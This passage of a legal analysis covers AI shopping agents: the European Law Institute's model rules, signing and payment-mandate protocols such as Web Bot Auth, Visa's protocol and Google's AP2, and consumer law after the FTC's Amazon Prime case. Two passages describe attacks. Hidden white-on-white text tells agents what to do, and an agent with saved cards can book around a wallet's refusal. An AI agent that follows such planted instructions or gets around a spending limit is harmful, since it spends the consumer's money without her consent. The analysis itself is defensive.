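Article 12 requires providers of digital assistants to disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as a commission for choosing one hotel over another. In 2023, the Institute had considered a stricter rule that would have allowed an agent to serve only one side of a transaction. It preferred disclosure because the stricter rule might have prevented online marketplaces from offering agents.

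Under article 15, a provider must warn users if it becomes aware of problematic trading partners. This could protect Ana from a fraudulent hotel, but an honest hotel could lose a lot of business over a mistaken warning. A fair provider would tell the hotel about the warning and give it a way to respond.

### Objections from Sophia Tang and Dirk Staudenmayer

Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, welcomed the attempt to clarify responsibilities but questioned the theory behind it. The drafters treat AI agents as tools, but she found "agent-like" features in their rules and asked whether the approach really differed from agency law. Article 22 supports her point, because it gives Ana much the same defence as a customer would have if a human assistant had acted without authority. If legislators adopt that defence, they should consider adopting apparent authority as well, since it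 protects the business.

Tang also thought that the rules could be unfair to businesses when agents behave unpredictably, and that some liability provisions might burden providers enough to discourage innovation. These concerns conflict, because if the provider doesn't pay for the €260 room, Ana or the hotel must. The Model Rules put much of the burden on providers, which is defensible as long as they can buy insurance at a reasonable price. Participants at the event discussed insurance and the argument that providers can avoid the risk most easily.

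Dirk Staudenmayer, who heads a unit in the European Commission's justice department, praised the Institute's contribution to legal certainty but warned that some provisions might go too far and hold back innovation through rigid obligations. His view matters because the Commission proposes EU legislation.

In her brief recorded reply, Sørensen stressed the rules' focus on transparency, accountability and consumer safeguards, and agreed that they could also serve as a basis for model contract terms. This partly addresses Staudenmayer's worry about rigidity, since companies can adapt contract terms more easily than statutes, but it doesn't address Tang's concern about businesses that did nothing wrong.

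Busch gave a fuller answer to the argument about innovation in July 2026. He accepts that regulators who act early might misjudge a technology that is still changing, but he thinks delay is the greater danger. In his view, the EU regulated online platforms only after intervention had become difficult and costly. Legal uncertainty can also deter companies from offering agents in Europe. Even so, he recommends gradual reform. The Commission would first explain how existing directives apply to agents and use its planned Digital Fairness Act to close the most serious gaps. Detailed technical rules would follow once it was clear which protocols businesses had adopted.

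Another reporter, Christian Twigg-Flesner, argues in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law* (2025) that the Model Rules provide a template for developing consumer law in the United Kingdom.

### Model contract terms

The Institute is now turning its rules into clauses that companies can copy into their contracts. It is working with UNCITRAL, the UN body behind the Model Law, on a project that runs from December 2025 to March 2027. The Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes clauses for consumer purchases and for dealings between businesses. The clauses will cover the supply of an agent and the purchases made through it. Tang sits on the project's advisory committee with Busch and Sørensen, so one of the rules' critics can influence the wording.

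Companies could put the clauses in a framework agreement between two parties or in the terms of a platform that many users join. For example, a booking platform might require agents to get the customer's approval for bookings above €200 and specify who pays if they don't. Every hotel and customer on the platform would then know the rules before a dispute arose.

The European Commission has its own expert group, which includes Busch, preparing model terms for AI contracting. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission eyes expert group for model terms in AI-powered contracts*, reported that the plan followed broad support for non-binding measures and that stakeholders had urged caution about new binding rules. Model terms are the easiest part of the Institute's work to put into practice because they need no legislation. But they bind only companies and customers who accept them, so they can't give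 Ana a right to use her agent at a hotel that wants to keep agents out.

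## How shopping and payment protocols identify an agent and record consent

Under the European Law Institute's rules, Ana's agent would have to identify itself to the hotel. It could send a line of text naming its provider, but anyone can copy that text. Internet and payment companies have been developing protocols that offer better evidence. Web Bot Auth and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol help a business check whose agent is contacting it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a mandate, a signed record of what the customer has allowed the agent to buy. A hotel should treat identity and consent as separate questions, because an agent can prove whose software it is and still book a room that Ana never wanted.

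All of these protocols use digital signatures. The signer creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can then use the public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed a message, and that nobody has since changed the signed parts.

### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth is a method of signing the requests that software sends to a website. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version, dated 1 September. Thibault Meunier works for Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Sandor Major works for Google. The document is a draft, not yet a standard, from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet.

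Websites have mostly recognised software by its user-agent string, which is easy to fake, or by its internet address. Many agent providers rent servers from cloud companies, so an address may show only who owns the server. Agreeing a password with every website would be impractical for a provider whose agent might visit any hotel in the world.

Suppose Ana's agent runs on its provider's servers and opens the hotel's booking page. With Web Bot Auth, its request has three extra lines:

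- **Signature-Agent** gives the web address where the provider publishes its public keys.
- **Signature-Input** lists the parts of the request that the signature covers. It also gives the time of signing, the expiry time, the key to use and a tag that identifies the method.
- **Signature** contains the signature itself.

The hotel's server fetches the published keys, finds the right one and checks the signature. It can store the keys for later visits or leave the checking to a company such as Cloudflare. If the check succeeds, the hotel knows the request came from someone who holds a key published at that address. It can then admit, limit or block all requests signed with keys from that address.

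The hotel has to check that the key was published at the address the agent gives. If it checked only whether it had seen the key before, an impostor could sign with its own key and give Meta's address, and the hotel would blame Meta for what the impostor did.

The hotel can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature. Meunier and Major also advise websites to distinguish an invalid signature from one they can't check, perhaps because the provider's key server is down. A hotel that treated both as forgeries could turn Ana away because of somebody else's technical fault.

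#### What the signature covers

The signature must cover at least the website's name or the page's full address. If it covers only the name, anyone who intercepts the request can reuse the signature on any page of the site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours and encourages providers to sign more of the request.

Even a more careful signature may not cover the choices an agent makes in a booking, because a form normally sends them in the body of the request. The signature covers the body only if the provider adds a separate code calculated from the body, which the draft does not require. A valid signature could therefore accompany an order for the $260 room without covering the room, the price or the cancellation terms.

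Meunier and Major write that a valid signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or "whether the request is authorized". The protocol doesn't identify the human user or define how a user delegates authority to software. It also doesn't stop a dishonest provider from abandoning one address and starting again at another.

Its main advantage is that nobody has to approve the signer. Ana could publish a key for free software running on her own laptop if she had a web address to host it. But the hotel would know nothing about that address, and if only Ana used it, every website she visited could recognise her by it.

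### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa developed its protocol with Cloudflare and introduced it in October 2025. It builds on Web Bot Auth but adds an approval process. The business, or a company acting for it, checks each signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. To connect to Visa's payment platform for agents, a provider must complete Visa's onboarding and meet its certification, compliance and security requirements.

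Two Cloudflare employees, Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe how the company checks a request for a shop:

1. It confirms that the request has a signature.
2. It finds the agent's public key, fetching it from the directory if necessary.
3. It confirms that the signature has not expired. (The one in their example lasts an hour.)
4. It checks that nobody has recently used the same one-time number, known as a nonce. A thief who copies the request can't send it again.
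5. It reads the tag, which shows whether the agent has come to browse or to pay.
6. It reassembles the signed text from the request.
7. It verifies the signature with the public key.

The signature covers both the website and the page, so nobody can move it from a room description to the checkout.

The agent can also tell the hotel whom it is shopping for. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) lets the agent, with the customer's consent, pass on an email address, phone number or loyalty number, or a reference to a card the business already has on file. The agent can also include a token, issued and signed by Visa, that identifies the customer. Mastercard's guide for merchants, *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, tells the business to check that the nonce sent with this information matches the one in the signed request. Otherwise someone could attach Ana's identity to a different agent's visit. With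 Ana's real email address, the hotel could warn her directly about a flood or a cancelled booking, which Ryanair often could not do for passengers who booked through agencies.

Visa goes further and tells merchants that the signature lets them verify that an agent "has the user's permission to act". The signature can't show this by itself, because the agent, not Ana, signs the request, and the tag shows only whether the agent is browsing or paying, not the price or cancellation policy. The signature does give the hotel a provider's assurance, backed by Visa's checks on the provider, that the agent is working for a real cardholder. That helps the hotel guard against card thieves, but it is weak evidence that Ana approved a non-refundable room for $260.

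Visa's payment platform, Visa Intelligent Commerce, includes purchase instructions that the customer has approved and controls in the card network. These could stop a purchase that the signature alone would allow.

Mastercard Agent Pay uses the same signing method with Mastercard's own directory of agents. Mastercard also prohibits agents from paying with a card the customer has saved with the merchant, even after the agent has logged in to her account. The agent must instead submit a special payment token, so the bank that issued the card knows software is paying and can adjust its fraud checks. An unidentified agent working in Ana's browser could click on her saved card, and the hotel and the bank might not notice.

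### Mandates in Google's AP2

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. It covers authorization and payment, while a commerce protocol such as Google's Universal Commerce Protocol handles product listings and order changes.

The current AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles. In Ana's booking, her agent, the hotel and the hotel's payment processor fill three of them. The fourth is the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment and would usually be her digital wallet. The fifth is the "trusted surface", a screen that shows Ana what she is approving and obtains her consent. One company may fill several roles, so the same company could supply the agent, the wallet and the screen.

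The trusted surface and every check on a mandate have to run on predictable code, not on a language model. The designers treat the agent as "a potential attacker" because it might make a mistake or follow instructions that somebody has planted on a web page. The agent must not be able to show Ana $195 while asking her to approve $260.

AP2 has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate records what the agent may buy, and the business checks it. A payment mandate covers the payment, and the wallet, the card network and the business's payment processor check it. Either type can be open, which sets conditions for a future purchase, or closed, which approves a particular one.

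#### If Ana is present

Suppose Ana is looking at her phone while the agent shops. The agent chooses a room, and the hotel returns a signed checkout with the final price. The trusted surface displays the purchase, Ana approves it with her fingerprint, and the system creates two closed mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment. The wallet checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the hotel, which compares the mandate with the checkout it signed and then takes payment.

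The $200 limit doesn't need to appear in either mandate, because Ana is approving a specific room and price. She should decline the $260 room when she sees the price. If she approves it without reading, the software has no basis for blocking the purchase, and the hotel has good evidence that she agreed. AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout would often work just as well when the customer is present.

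#### If Ana is on a plane

Mandates matter more when the customer is away. Suppose Ana is about to board a flight and wants the agent to book while she is in the air. The exchange would work as follows, based on the sample flows in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*:

1. Ana describes the room she wants. The agent drafts two open mandates, the trusted surface displays them, and she approves them. They name the agent's public key, so that other software can't use them.
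2. The agent selects a room, and the hotel returns a signed checkout.
3. The agent prepares two closed mandates for that room and signs them with its own key.
4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the wallet. The wallet checks that the purchase meets Ana's conditions and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the hotel. The hotel checks that the agent is buying what the hotel offered and that the purchase meets any conditions in the open checkout mandate. It then starts the payment.
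6. The payment processor checks the token. It issues a signed receipt for the payment, and the hotel issues one for the booking.

If the agent finds the $195 refundable room, the main fields could look like this:

| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Open version, approved by Ana | One refundable double room at any of four named hotels | Up to $200, to any of the same hotels, from one named card |
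| Closed version, signed by the agent | The hotel's signed checkout for a refundable double at $195 | $195 to this hotel from that card |
| Link to the purchase | A code calculated from the hotel's checkout | The same code |

The code in the last row is a hash. It would change if anyone altered the checkout, so the agent can't get a token for the $195 room and use it to pay for a different room.

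The $260 room should fail at step 4. The price limit belongs in the payment mandate, which can set an allowed range of amounts under AP2's *Payment Mandate*. The wallet compares $260 with Ana's maximum of $200, refuses to issue a token and sends the agent a signed error. The hotel has already produced a checkout but never receives a token. If the wallet misses the problem, the payment processor can still catch it when examining the same mandates.

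The wallet could also return an error that brings Ana back into the process. When she lands, she might decide $260 is acceptable after all and approve that room directly.

#### The $170 non-refundable room

A booking for the cheaper room is harder to stop, because $170 passes the wallet's check and the hotel has to detect that Ana wanted a refundable rate. The standard conditions for a checkout mandate are a list of allowed merchants and a list of acceptable items. The hotel compares the room's identification code with those on the item list. The booking fails at step 5 if the refundable and non-refundable rates have different codes and Ana's mandate lists only the refundable one. If both rates share a code, the booking goes through.

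Dates raise the same difficulty. AP2's examples involve shoes and socks, and one of the shoe codes includes the size. A hotel's code would need to include the night of the stay as well as the room type and rate. Otherwise an agent could book the wrong night and still satisfy the mandate. Developers may define new types of condition, and a standard one for cancellation terms would help hotels and airlines.

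### What AP2 asks of the hotel

A hotel that adopts AP2 is still the seller, responsible for its prices, its availability and honouring the booking. It also has to sign the final checkout, which AP2 describes as a signal that the merchant will fulfil the order. If the hotel's system signs a checkout for $2.60 by mistake, the signed checkout gives the customer better evidence of the offer than a screenshot would.

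The hotel can accept or decline an order, but it has to check the mandate before completing the sale and return a signed receipt either way. A rejection must include the reason, so that the agent can correct the order or tell Ana what went wrong. The hotel can also require Ana to confirm the booking herself if her conditions are unclear, for example if she asked for "a nice room" rather than a particular one. It may delegate the checks to its payment processor, and a small hotel probably should.

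The hotel and the commerce protocol largely determine what the checkout contains. In AP2's sample, the merchant's signed checkout includes a 30-day returns policy. A hotel would be wise to include its cancellation terms in the same way, so that the record shows the terms it offered as well as the price. The trusted surface could show Ana those terms if she is present. If she is on a plane, only the agent reads them before the purchase, so it remains uncertain whether the hotel has informed her.

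The hotel is also partly responsible for keeping evidence. In a dispute, the parties can gather the mandates and receipts and check that the codes match. The hotel should have the checkout mandate and its receipt, but it may need its payment processor to produce the payment mandate. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these records, and it doesn't yet have an automated way to request them.

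The specification doesn't include a procedure for refunds or rules on who bears a loss. It is meant to supply evidence that payment networks can use when they write their own rules on liability. The hotel must therefore still handle Ana's refund through its usual channels. If there is a chargeback, the hotel can show the bank the mandate, but this doesn't guarantee that the hotel will win.

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol combines a checkout with a limited payment token. If the token limits only the amount spent, it would not stop the agent from choosing the $170 rate, just as a wallet's spending cap would not.

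### When the evidence falls short of consent

If the agent's signature is valid, Visa has approved its provider, and the token correctly identifies Ana, the hotel knows whose software is calling and which customer it is working for. The same checks would pass whether the agent was booking the right room, the $260 room or forty rooms. Only a mandate or a message from Ana can show the hotel what she approved. The protocols don't determine whether she must pay for a purchase beyond that approval, which is a question of contract law.

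The value of a mandate depends on who signed it. AP2 lets Ana sign with her own credential, but it also lets an agent provider sign for her after obtaining her consent on its own screen. The sample open mandate in AP2's documentation is signed with a key labelled as the agent provider's. If Ana later denies approving the purchase, a mandate of this kind proves what the provider recorded but can't independently show that the record is correct. A hotel that expects to rely on mandates in disputes should find out who signs the ones it accepts.

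A mandate can also be wrong from the start, because the agent drafts the conditions from its understanding of what Ana said. If it leaves out the word "refundable", the trusted surface will display the mandate without it, and Ana has to notice the omission while boarding a plane. AP2 requires the agent to repeat its understanding back to her, which should catch some of these errors. The protocol is much better at detecting that an agent has departed from a mandate than that it misunderstood the customer before she signed.

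Mastercard and Google released Verifiable Intent in March 2026 to narrow this gap. It links the customer's verified identity, her exact instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-evident record. If Ana asked for a refundable room and the agent left that out of the mandate, the record could show that the agent made the mistake. That evidence would help her most in a claim against the provider.

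Privacy rules require the agent to give each recipient only the conditions it needs for its check, so the wallet receives Ana's $200 limit but the hotel might not. This is sensible, because a hotel that knew her maximum might be tempted to charge it. But it also means the hotel will often have no reason to suspect a mistake when the price is over her limit.

#### Agents that don't take part

An agent can also bypass the mandate. If it has access to Ana's browser and saved cards, it can still book the $260 room on the hotel's ordinary website after the wallet refuses. A customer who relies on a limit in a mandate should not give the same agent another way to pay.

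Most of the agent orders Forter counts already go through ordinary websites. Such an order could include a Web Bot Auth signature but not an AP2 mandate, because mandates are sent through a commerce protocol, not a web form. Signing is also voluntary, and neither Comet nor Muse identified itself to Amazon.

Since a signature makes an agent easier to block, a business that wants honest agents to sign should offer them something in return, such as fewer CAPTCHAs or a reliable checkout. It also shouldn't treat all unsigned requests as suspicious, because people using ordinary browsers don't sign theirs.

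### Who decides which agents to trust

Web Bot Auth works without a central list, but most hotels don't have time to investigate every address that signs a request, so they will rely on somebody else's list. Visa and Mastercard each keep one. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would automatically let every agent registered with either company past a website's other bot defences. They suggest it for shops that want to block most automated traffic without losing sales from agents authorized to buy.

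This would be convenient for a small hotel. But if thousands of businesses used the setting and blocked other software, a new provider would need approval from a card company before its customers could shop normally. Ana's free software would be unlikely to get approval, because it has no company behind it to go through Visa's certification. The card companies also benefit when agents pay by card, so they are not neutral judges of a provider that prefers bank transfers.

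A licensed payment company in Europe has a legal right to access its customers' bank accounts, but an agent provider that a card company rejects has no comparable right to access shops. It would have to persuade individual businesses to accept it, or argue that the card company had broken competition law.

When a provider signs an AP2 mandate for its customer, whoever checks the mandate also needs a list of providers whose signatures it trusts. A separate IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes a common format for describing agents that use Web Bot Auth. This could make it easier for businesses to combine lists from several sources, so that no single company controls which agents are listed.

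A hotel can reduce the harm by using these lists to decide which agents may skip extra checks, rather than which agents to let in. If an agent isn't listed, the hotel can text Ana to ask her to confirm the booking. That takes her a few seconds and gives the hotel better evidence of her consent than the agent's place on Visa's list would.

### Adoption and changes by late 2026

The large card networks have converged on the same method of identifying agents, Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare (2025) announced that Visa and Mastercard were building it into their products and that Cloudflare was also working with American Express. In April 2026 American Express released tools for developers. Its cardholders can link a card to an agent, then use the American Express app to see which agents they have authorized and which purchases are pending.

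Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for logging in without passwords, and two of the alliance's working groups will continue developing it. Mastercard lists Fiserv, IBM, Worldpay and Adyen among the partners for Verifiable Intent, and says it is designed to work with AP2, the Universal Commerce Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol. These announcements show which companies support a protocol but don't show how many orders use it. Verifiable Intent was at version 0.1 when Mastercard described it, and AP2 is at version 0.2.

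The specifications are also changing quickly. Web Bot Auth used to allow signed requests without the line that shows where to find the provider's keys, but Meunier and Major now require that line. They have removed their own rules on nonces and refer developers to the general standard for signing web requests. Visa's protocol, as Lohe and Allen described it in 2025, requires a nonce.

The signature tags may cause more trouble. The current Web Bot Auth draft requires the tag "web-bot-auth" and allows websites to discard signatures with any other tag. In Lohe and Allen's list of checks, Visa's and Mastercard's agents use separate tags for browsing and paying. Hotel software that followed the draft strictly and did not also recognise those tags could discard the signature of an agent that Visa had approved.

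AP2 has a similar problem with version numbers. The business must match the type and version of each mandate exactly, so software written for version 1 of a checkout mandate should reject version 2. But the documentation is not yet consistent about whether a closed checkout mandate must include the version number, since it requires the number in one place and gives the required value without it in another. A hotel that writes its own software from these documents should expect to revise it and, in the meantime, keep a working phone number for guests whose agents are rejected.

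## The Amazon Prime case and misleading design shown to an agent

Most agents still shop on web pages built for people, and some of those pages contain dark patterns, or misleading designs. The leading American case on such designs is the Federal Trade Commission's lawsuit over Amazon Prime, which is separate from the agency's monopoly case against Amazon. Amazon settled the Prime case in September 2025 for $2.5 billion. That case involved customers who viewed the screens themselves. The law is less clear when an agent reads the same screens for them, and even less clear when a business writes something that only the agent can read.

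### Joining Prime and leaving it

Prime gives members faster delivery, video streaming and other benefits for $14.99 a month or $139 a year. The fees bring in $25 billion a year, according to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023).

Amazon offered Prime to shoppers on a page that interrupted the checkout. In February 2020 the page had a large orange button reading "Get FREE Two-Day Delivery" and a plain blue link for people who did not want "fast, FREE delivery". A shopper had to click one of them to continue. Clicking the orange button enrolled her in Prime without a confirmation page, and she remained a member even if she abandoned her order. The price and the automatic renewal appeared in small print underneath. On one mobile version, a panel fixed to the bottom of the screen hid the renewal terms until the shopper scrolled, but the button to join was always visible.

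Customers could join Prime in one or two clicks, but the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in the online cancellation process. The count presumably includes the account page where the customer started. From there, a button marked "End Membership" led to a page about the benefits the customer would lose, then a page of alternative plans, then a page with the real cancellation button. Amazon's internal name for the process was Iliad, which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's epic about a long war. Amazon shortened the process in early 2023, shortly before the FTC sued.

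### What the statute requires

The FTC relied mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). It covers online sales with a "negative option", meaning that the seller treats the customer's silence as agreement to pay. A subscription that renews unless she cancels is the usual example. The seller must do three things:

- disclose all the important terms clearly and conspicuously before obtaining the customer's billing information;
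- obtain her express informed consent before charging her;
- give her a simple way to stop the charges.

A breach of ROSCA also breaches section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices in general.

### The rulings before trial

Amazon first asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that customers consented by clicking a button and that a reasonable user could navigate the cancellation pages. Judge John Chun of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington refused in his *Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2024). Courthouse News reported that a judge can only rarely decide, without hearing evidence, that a page could not deceive a reasonable consumer.

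Both sides then asked Chun to decide the case without a trial. On 17 September, he ruled on part of one of the three duties in his *Order* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025). Amazon had collected shoppers' card details on one page and disclosed Prime's terms on the next. ROSCA requires businesses to disclose the terms first, so Chun held that Amazon had broken the law and that no reasonable jury could find otherwise.

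Chun left the rest to a jury. "Clear" means reasonably understandable and "conspicuous" means readily noticeable, and the evidence on both conflicted. The FTC had Amazon's surveys, in which many departing members said they had joined by accident, and an internal document calling unintended sign-ups "an unspoken cancer". Amazon had expert evidence that shoppers are used to such pages and understand what the orange button does. On cancellation, Chun defined "simple" as "readily understood or performed". Amazon's research suggested that customers could find and complete the process. The FTC showed that many people who gave up halfway never clicked to keep their membership and then used no Prime benefits for 90 days.

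Chun also ruled that two executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, would be personally liable if Amazon was.

### The 2025 settlement

The trial began on 22 September 2025, and the parties settled on its fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people.

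The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025) requires Amazon to give customers a clear way to decline Prime without making them say they don't want free shipping. The button to join must mention Prime membership. Every sign-up page must show the price and use "renews" or a similar word. Customers must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join, and the process must not be difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming.

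Members who joined through the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period qualified for automatic refunds of up to $51. Members who used up to ten could submit a claim.

The settlement lasts ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations, except as the order specifically states. Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the orange button or Iliad was unlawful. Other businesses have good reason to avoid such designs, but the only breach a judge found was collecting card details too early.

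### The same page in front of an agent

Suppose a hotel chain copies the old Prime page to sell a membership at $14.99 a month. Ana sends her agent to book a room, and it clicks an orange button labeled "Get FREE breakfast". She notices the charges three months later.

What an agent can miss depends on how it reads the page. An agent that reads the page's code receives the small print in the same form as the large print. An agent that works from screenshots, as Comet's assistant does, can miss terms that appear only after scrolling, much as a person can. Experiments are needed to measure how often agents fall for such designs, but the legal problem arises whenever one does.

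ROSCA's timing rule protects Ana best. If the chain obtained her card details before disclosing the terms, it broke the law, whether a person or an agent read the page. The rule concerns the order of those two steps, so nobody has to work out what an agent noticed.

The rule on consent is harder to apply. The chain would argue that the agent is Ana's tool, so its click was her consent. State laws on electronic contracts support treating the agent as her tool, but ROSCA, a federal statute, requires the consumer's *informed* consent. Attributing the click to Ana doesn't show that she knew about a subscription. The chain would have a better case if she had told the agent to join any scheme that saved her money, but an instruction to book a room doesn't authorise a monthly charge.

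A chain should not be able to defend a long cancellation process by arguing that an agent could complete it in seconds, as one could with Iliad's pages. ROSCA requires a simple mechanism for consumers, many of whom have no agent. A chain that let agents join but blocked them from cancelling would have an even weaker defense. Amazon's settlement would probably prohibit this for Prime if a court accepted that an agent's connection was the "medium" the customer had used to join.

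Agents would also weaken the evidence in such cases. In the Prime refunds, low use of benefits counted as a sign that someone had joined by mistake. If Ana's agent claims free breakfast on every trip, she will look like a satisfied member even if she has never heard of the scheme.

### Deception of a reasonable consumer

The general rules of section 5 also matter because some dark patterns don't involve a subscription. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something important to their choice.

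There is a good argument that this still protects Ana. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the hotel misled a particular person, and the hotel shows the same page to people without agents. Also, if the agent repeats the false claim that breakfast is free and Ana approves the booking, the hotel has misled her just as if she had read the page herself. When a practice targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond, and customers who use agents could be such a group.

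The hotel would reply that deception requires a person with a false belief. If the agent clicked without consulting Ana, she had no belief about breakfast. The hotel could add that the agent had processed the small print, even if a hurried guest would have missed it.

The first reply is somewhat persuasive when the hotel sends an offer only to agents, for example through a commerce protocol, but much less so when the offer is on a public web page. The second does not account for the purpose of conspicuous disclosure, which is to make the terms noticeable to consumers.

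Ana can't sue under section 5 or ROSCA herself, because only public authorities can enforce them. She would have to sue under a state consumer law, and many of those require her to show that the deception caused her loss. The agent's log could help her show which words the agent relied on.

### Injury the consumer could not reasonably avoid

Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Small losses to many people can count as substantial injury. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone believed something false, so this test is easier to apply when software, not the customer, read the page.

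The dispute would be about whether Ana could have avoided the charge. The hotel would say she could have booked the room herself, chosen a more careful agent or told it to ask before every purchase. Ana would answer that she had no reason to expect a subscription on a page for booking rooms.

An older case supports her. In 2016 another federal judge in Seattle held that Amazon had unfairly billed parents for purchases their children made inside apps. As with an agent, someone other than the account holder made the purchase and the account holder paid. Amazon argued that parents could have used its parental controls, but the judge thought it unreasonable to expect them to anticipate charges in apps labelled as free. The comparison isn't perfect, because Ana deliberately gave her agent the power to buy. The case should still help her dispute a charge unrelated to the task, but it would help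 less if the agent only chose a poor room.

### The average consumer in EU law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits practices that mislead or pressure the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. A misleading practice is prohibited only if it is likely to change that consumer's decision about a purchase. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that biases can affect even the average consumer's decisions.

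Ana could argue that delegating the booking, and approving it later if she does, count as her own decisions. The directive also allows a court to consider the average member of a targeted group. But the directive protects a consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and if the agent buys without asking her, she has no decision for the design to distort. The Court's recognition that people have biases doesn't help her either, because software may have different weaknesses.

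Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026), in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, advise against fundamentally changing the average consumer test. They recommend that courts give more weight to how a digital setting can make anyone vulnerable. Their advice is about people in general, but relying on an agent could be one such setting.

Some European rules avoid the problem. The directive blacklists some practices as always unfair, such as calling a product free when the customer must pay for it. The Consumer Rights Directive also entitles a customer to a refund of any extra charge that a seller added through a box she had to untick. If the hotel pre-selected a €15 breakfast and Ana's agent left the box ticked, she could reclaim the €15 without proving what the agent understood.

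#### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25 prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It applies to platforms that publish other people's offers, such as hotel booking sites, but exempts small firms. It does not cover a hotel that sells only its own rooms.

The Act's wording could cover agents. It defines an interface as any software, including a website, which could include the connection an agent uses. Ana also arguably remains the user of a booking site when her software visits it. But article 25 again protects a person's decisions, and it excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. That directive normally covers misleading offers to consumers, so article 25 would seldom give Ana extra protection.

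### The United Kingdom's 2024 Act

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 keeps the average consumer test in British law. It also lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fine businesses without first going to court.

*AI shopping agents*, by the law firm CMS, notes that the Act defines a commercial practice broadly, as any act or omission relating to the promotion or supply of a product to a consumer. A hotel page that Ana's agent reads fits that definition, because the hotel is still promoting a room to her. Leaving required information out of an offer can breach the Act even if nobody suffers harm. Agent providers must comply too, so a provider that put a false countdown timer beside its request for Ana's approval could break the law.

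CMS suggests that giving the required information to an agent might be enough if the agent is the consumer's own, though it accepts that the rules assume a person reviews and places the order. Pinsent Masons thought this probably would not be enough.

If a court accepts CMS's view that informing the agent informs the customer, it should also treat deceiving the agent as deceiving the customer. A hotel can't fairly claim that telling Ana's agent the cancellation terms informed her, and also that lying to the agent about them misled nobody.

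#### The CMA's guidance and research paper

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) covers only agents that a business itself uses. A hotel is as responsible under this guidance for its own AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed the software. It should tell customers they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions, train the agent to respect customers' rights, check its work regularly and correct problems quickly. A breach can cost the hotel up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

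None of this covers how the hotel should treat Ana's agent. One example, a company whose AI finds deals for customers, is close to an agent provider's business. The CMA expects such a company to disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranked the results and any links with suppliers.

*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper the CMA published the same day, does discuss agents that consumers use. They could save people time, switch them to better deals and manage their subscriptions, and the benefits could be greatest for people who find markets hard to deal with. But an agent might not be a "faithful servant". It could steer its user towards products that earn somebody else more money, and personalisation could make this hard to notice. The paper also warns of costly errors, of customers who stop checking the agent's work, and of lock-in if they can't move their data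 to another provider.

The paper describes consumers' agents as narrow tools that usually ask for confirmation. That was fair in March but became dated within months as Muse spread. Its legal position is more durable because it depends on the effect on consumers' decisions, not the novelty of the technology. That position helps Ana if her agent relays a false claim to her, but it leaves the same uncertainty as the EU test if the agent buys without asking.

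### Text that only the agent can read

A hotel could go further and use prompt injection, for example by hiding its instruction to agents in white letters on a white background. CMS asks whether businesses might adopt practices that trick consumers' agents but that consumers can't see. Unlike with the orange button, a regulator who opened the page in an ordinary browser wouldn't see the problem.

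Tests based on a reasonable or average consumer fit hidden instructions badly, because no consumer can read the instructions or be directly misled by them. In the EU, a regulator could argue that hiding them breaches the general duty of professional diligence, but it would still have to show an effect on the consumer's behaviour. The European Law Institute's proposed rule against manipulating digital assistants would remove that difficulty.

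The American unfairness test fits much better, because Ana can't avoid a trap she can't see and the instruction has no benefit to weigh against her loss.

Ana would also have a stronger contract claim than she had over the $260 room, because this time the hotel deliberately caused the mistake. She would need proof, so her agent's provider should keep a copy of the page as the agent received it.

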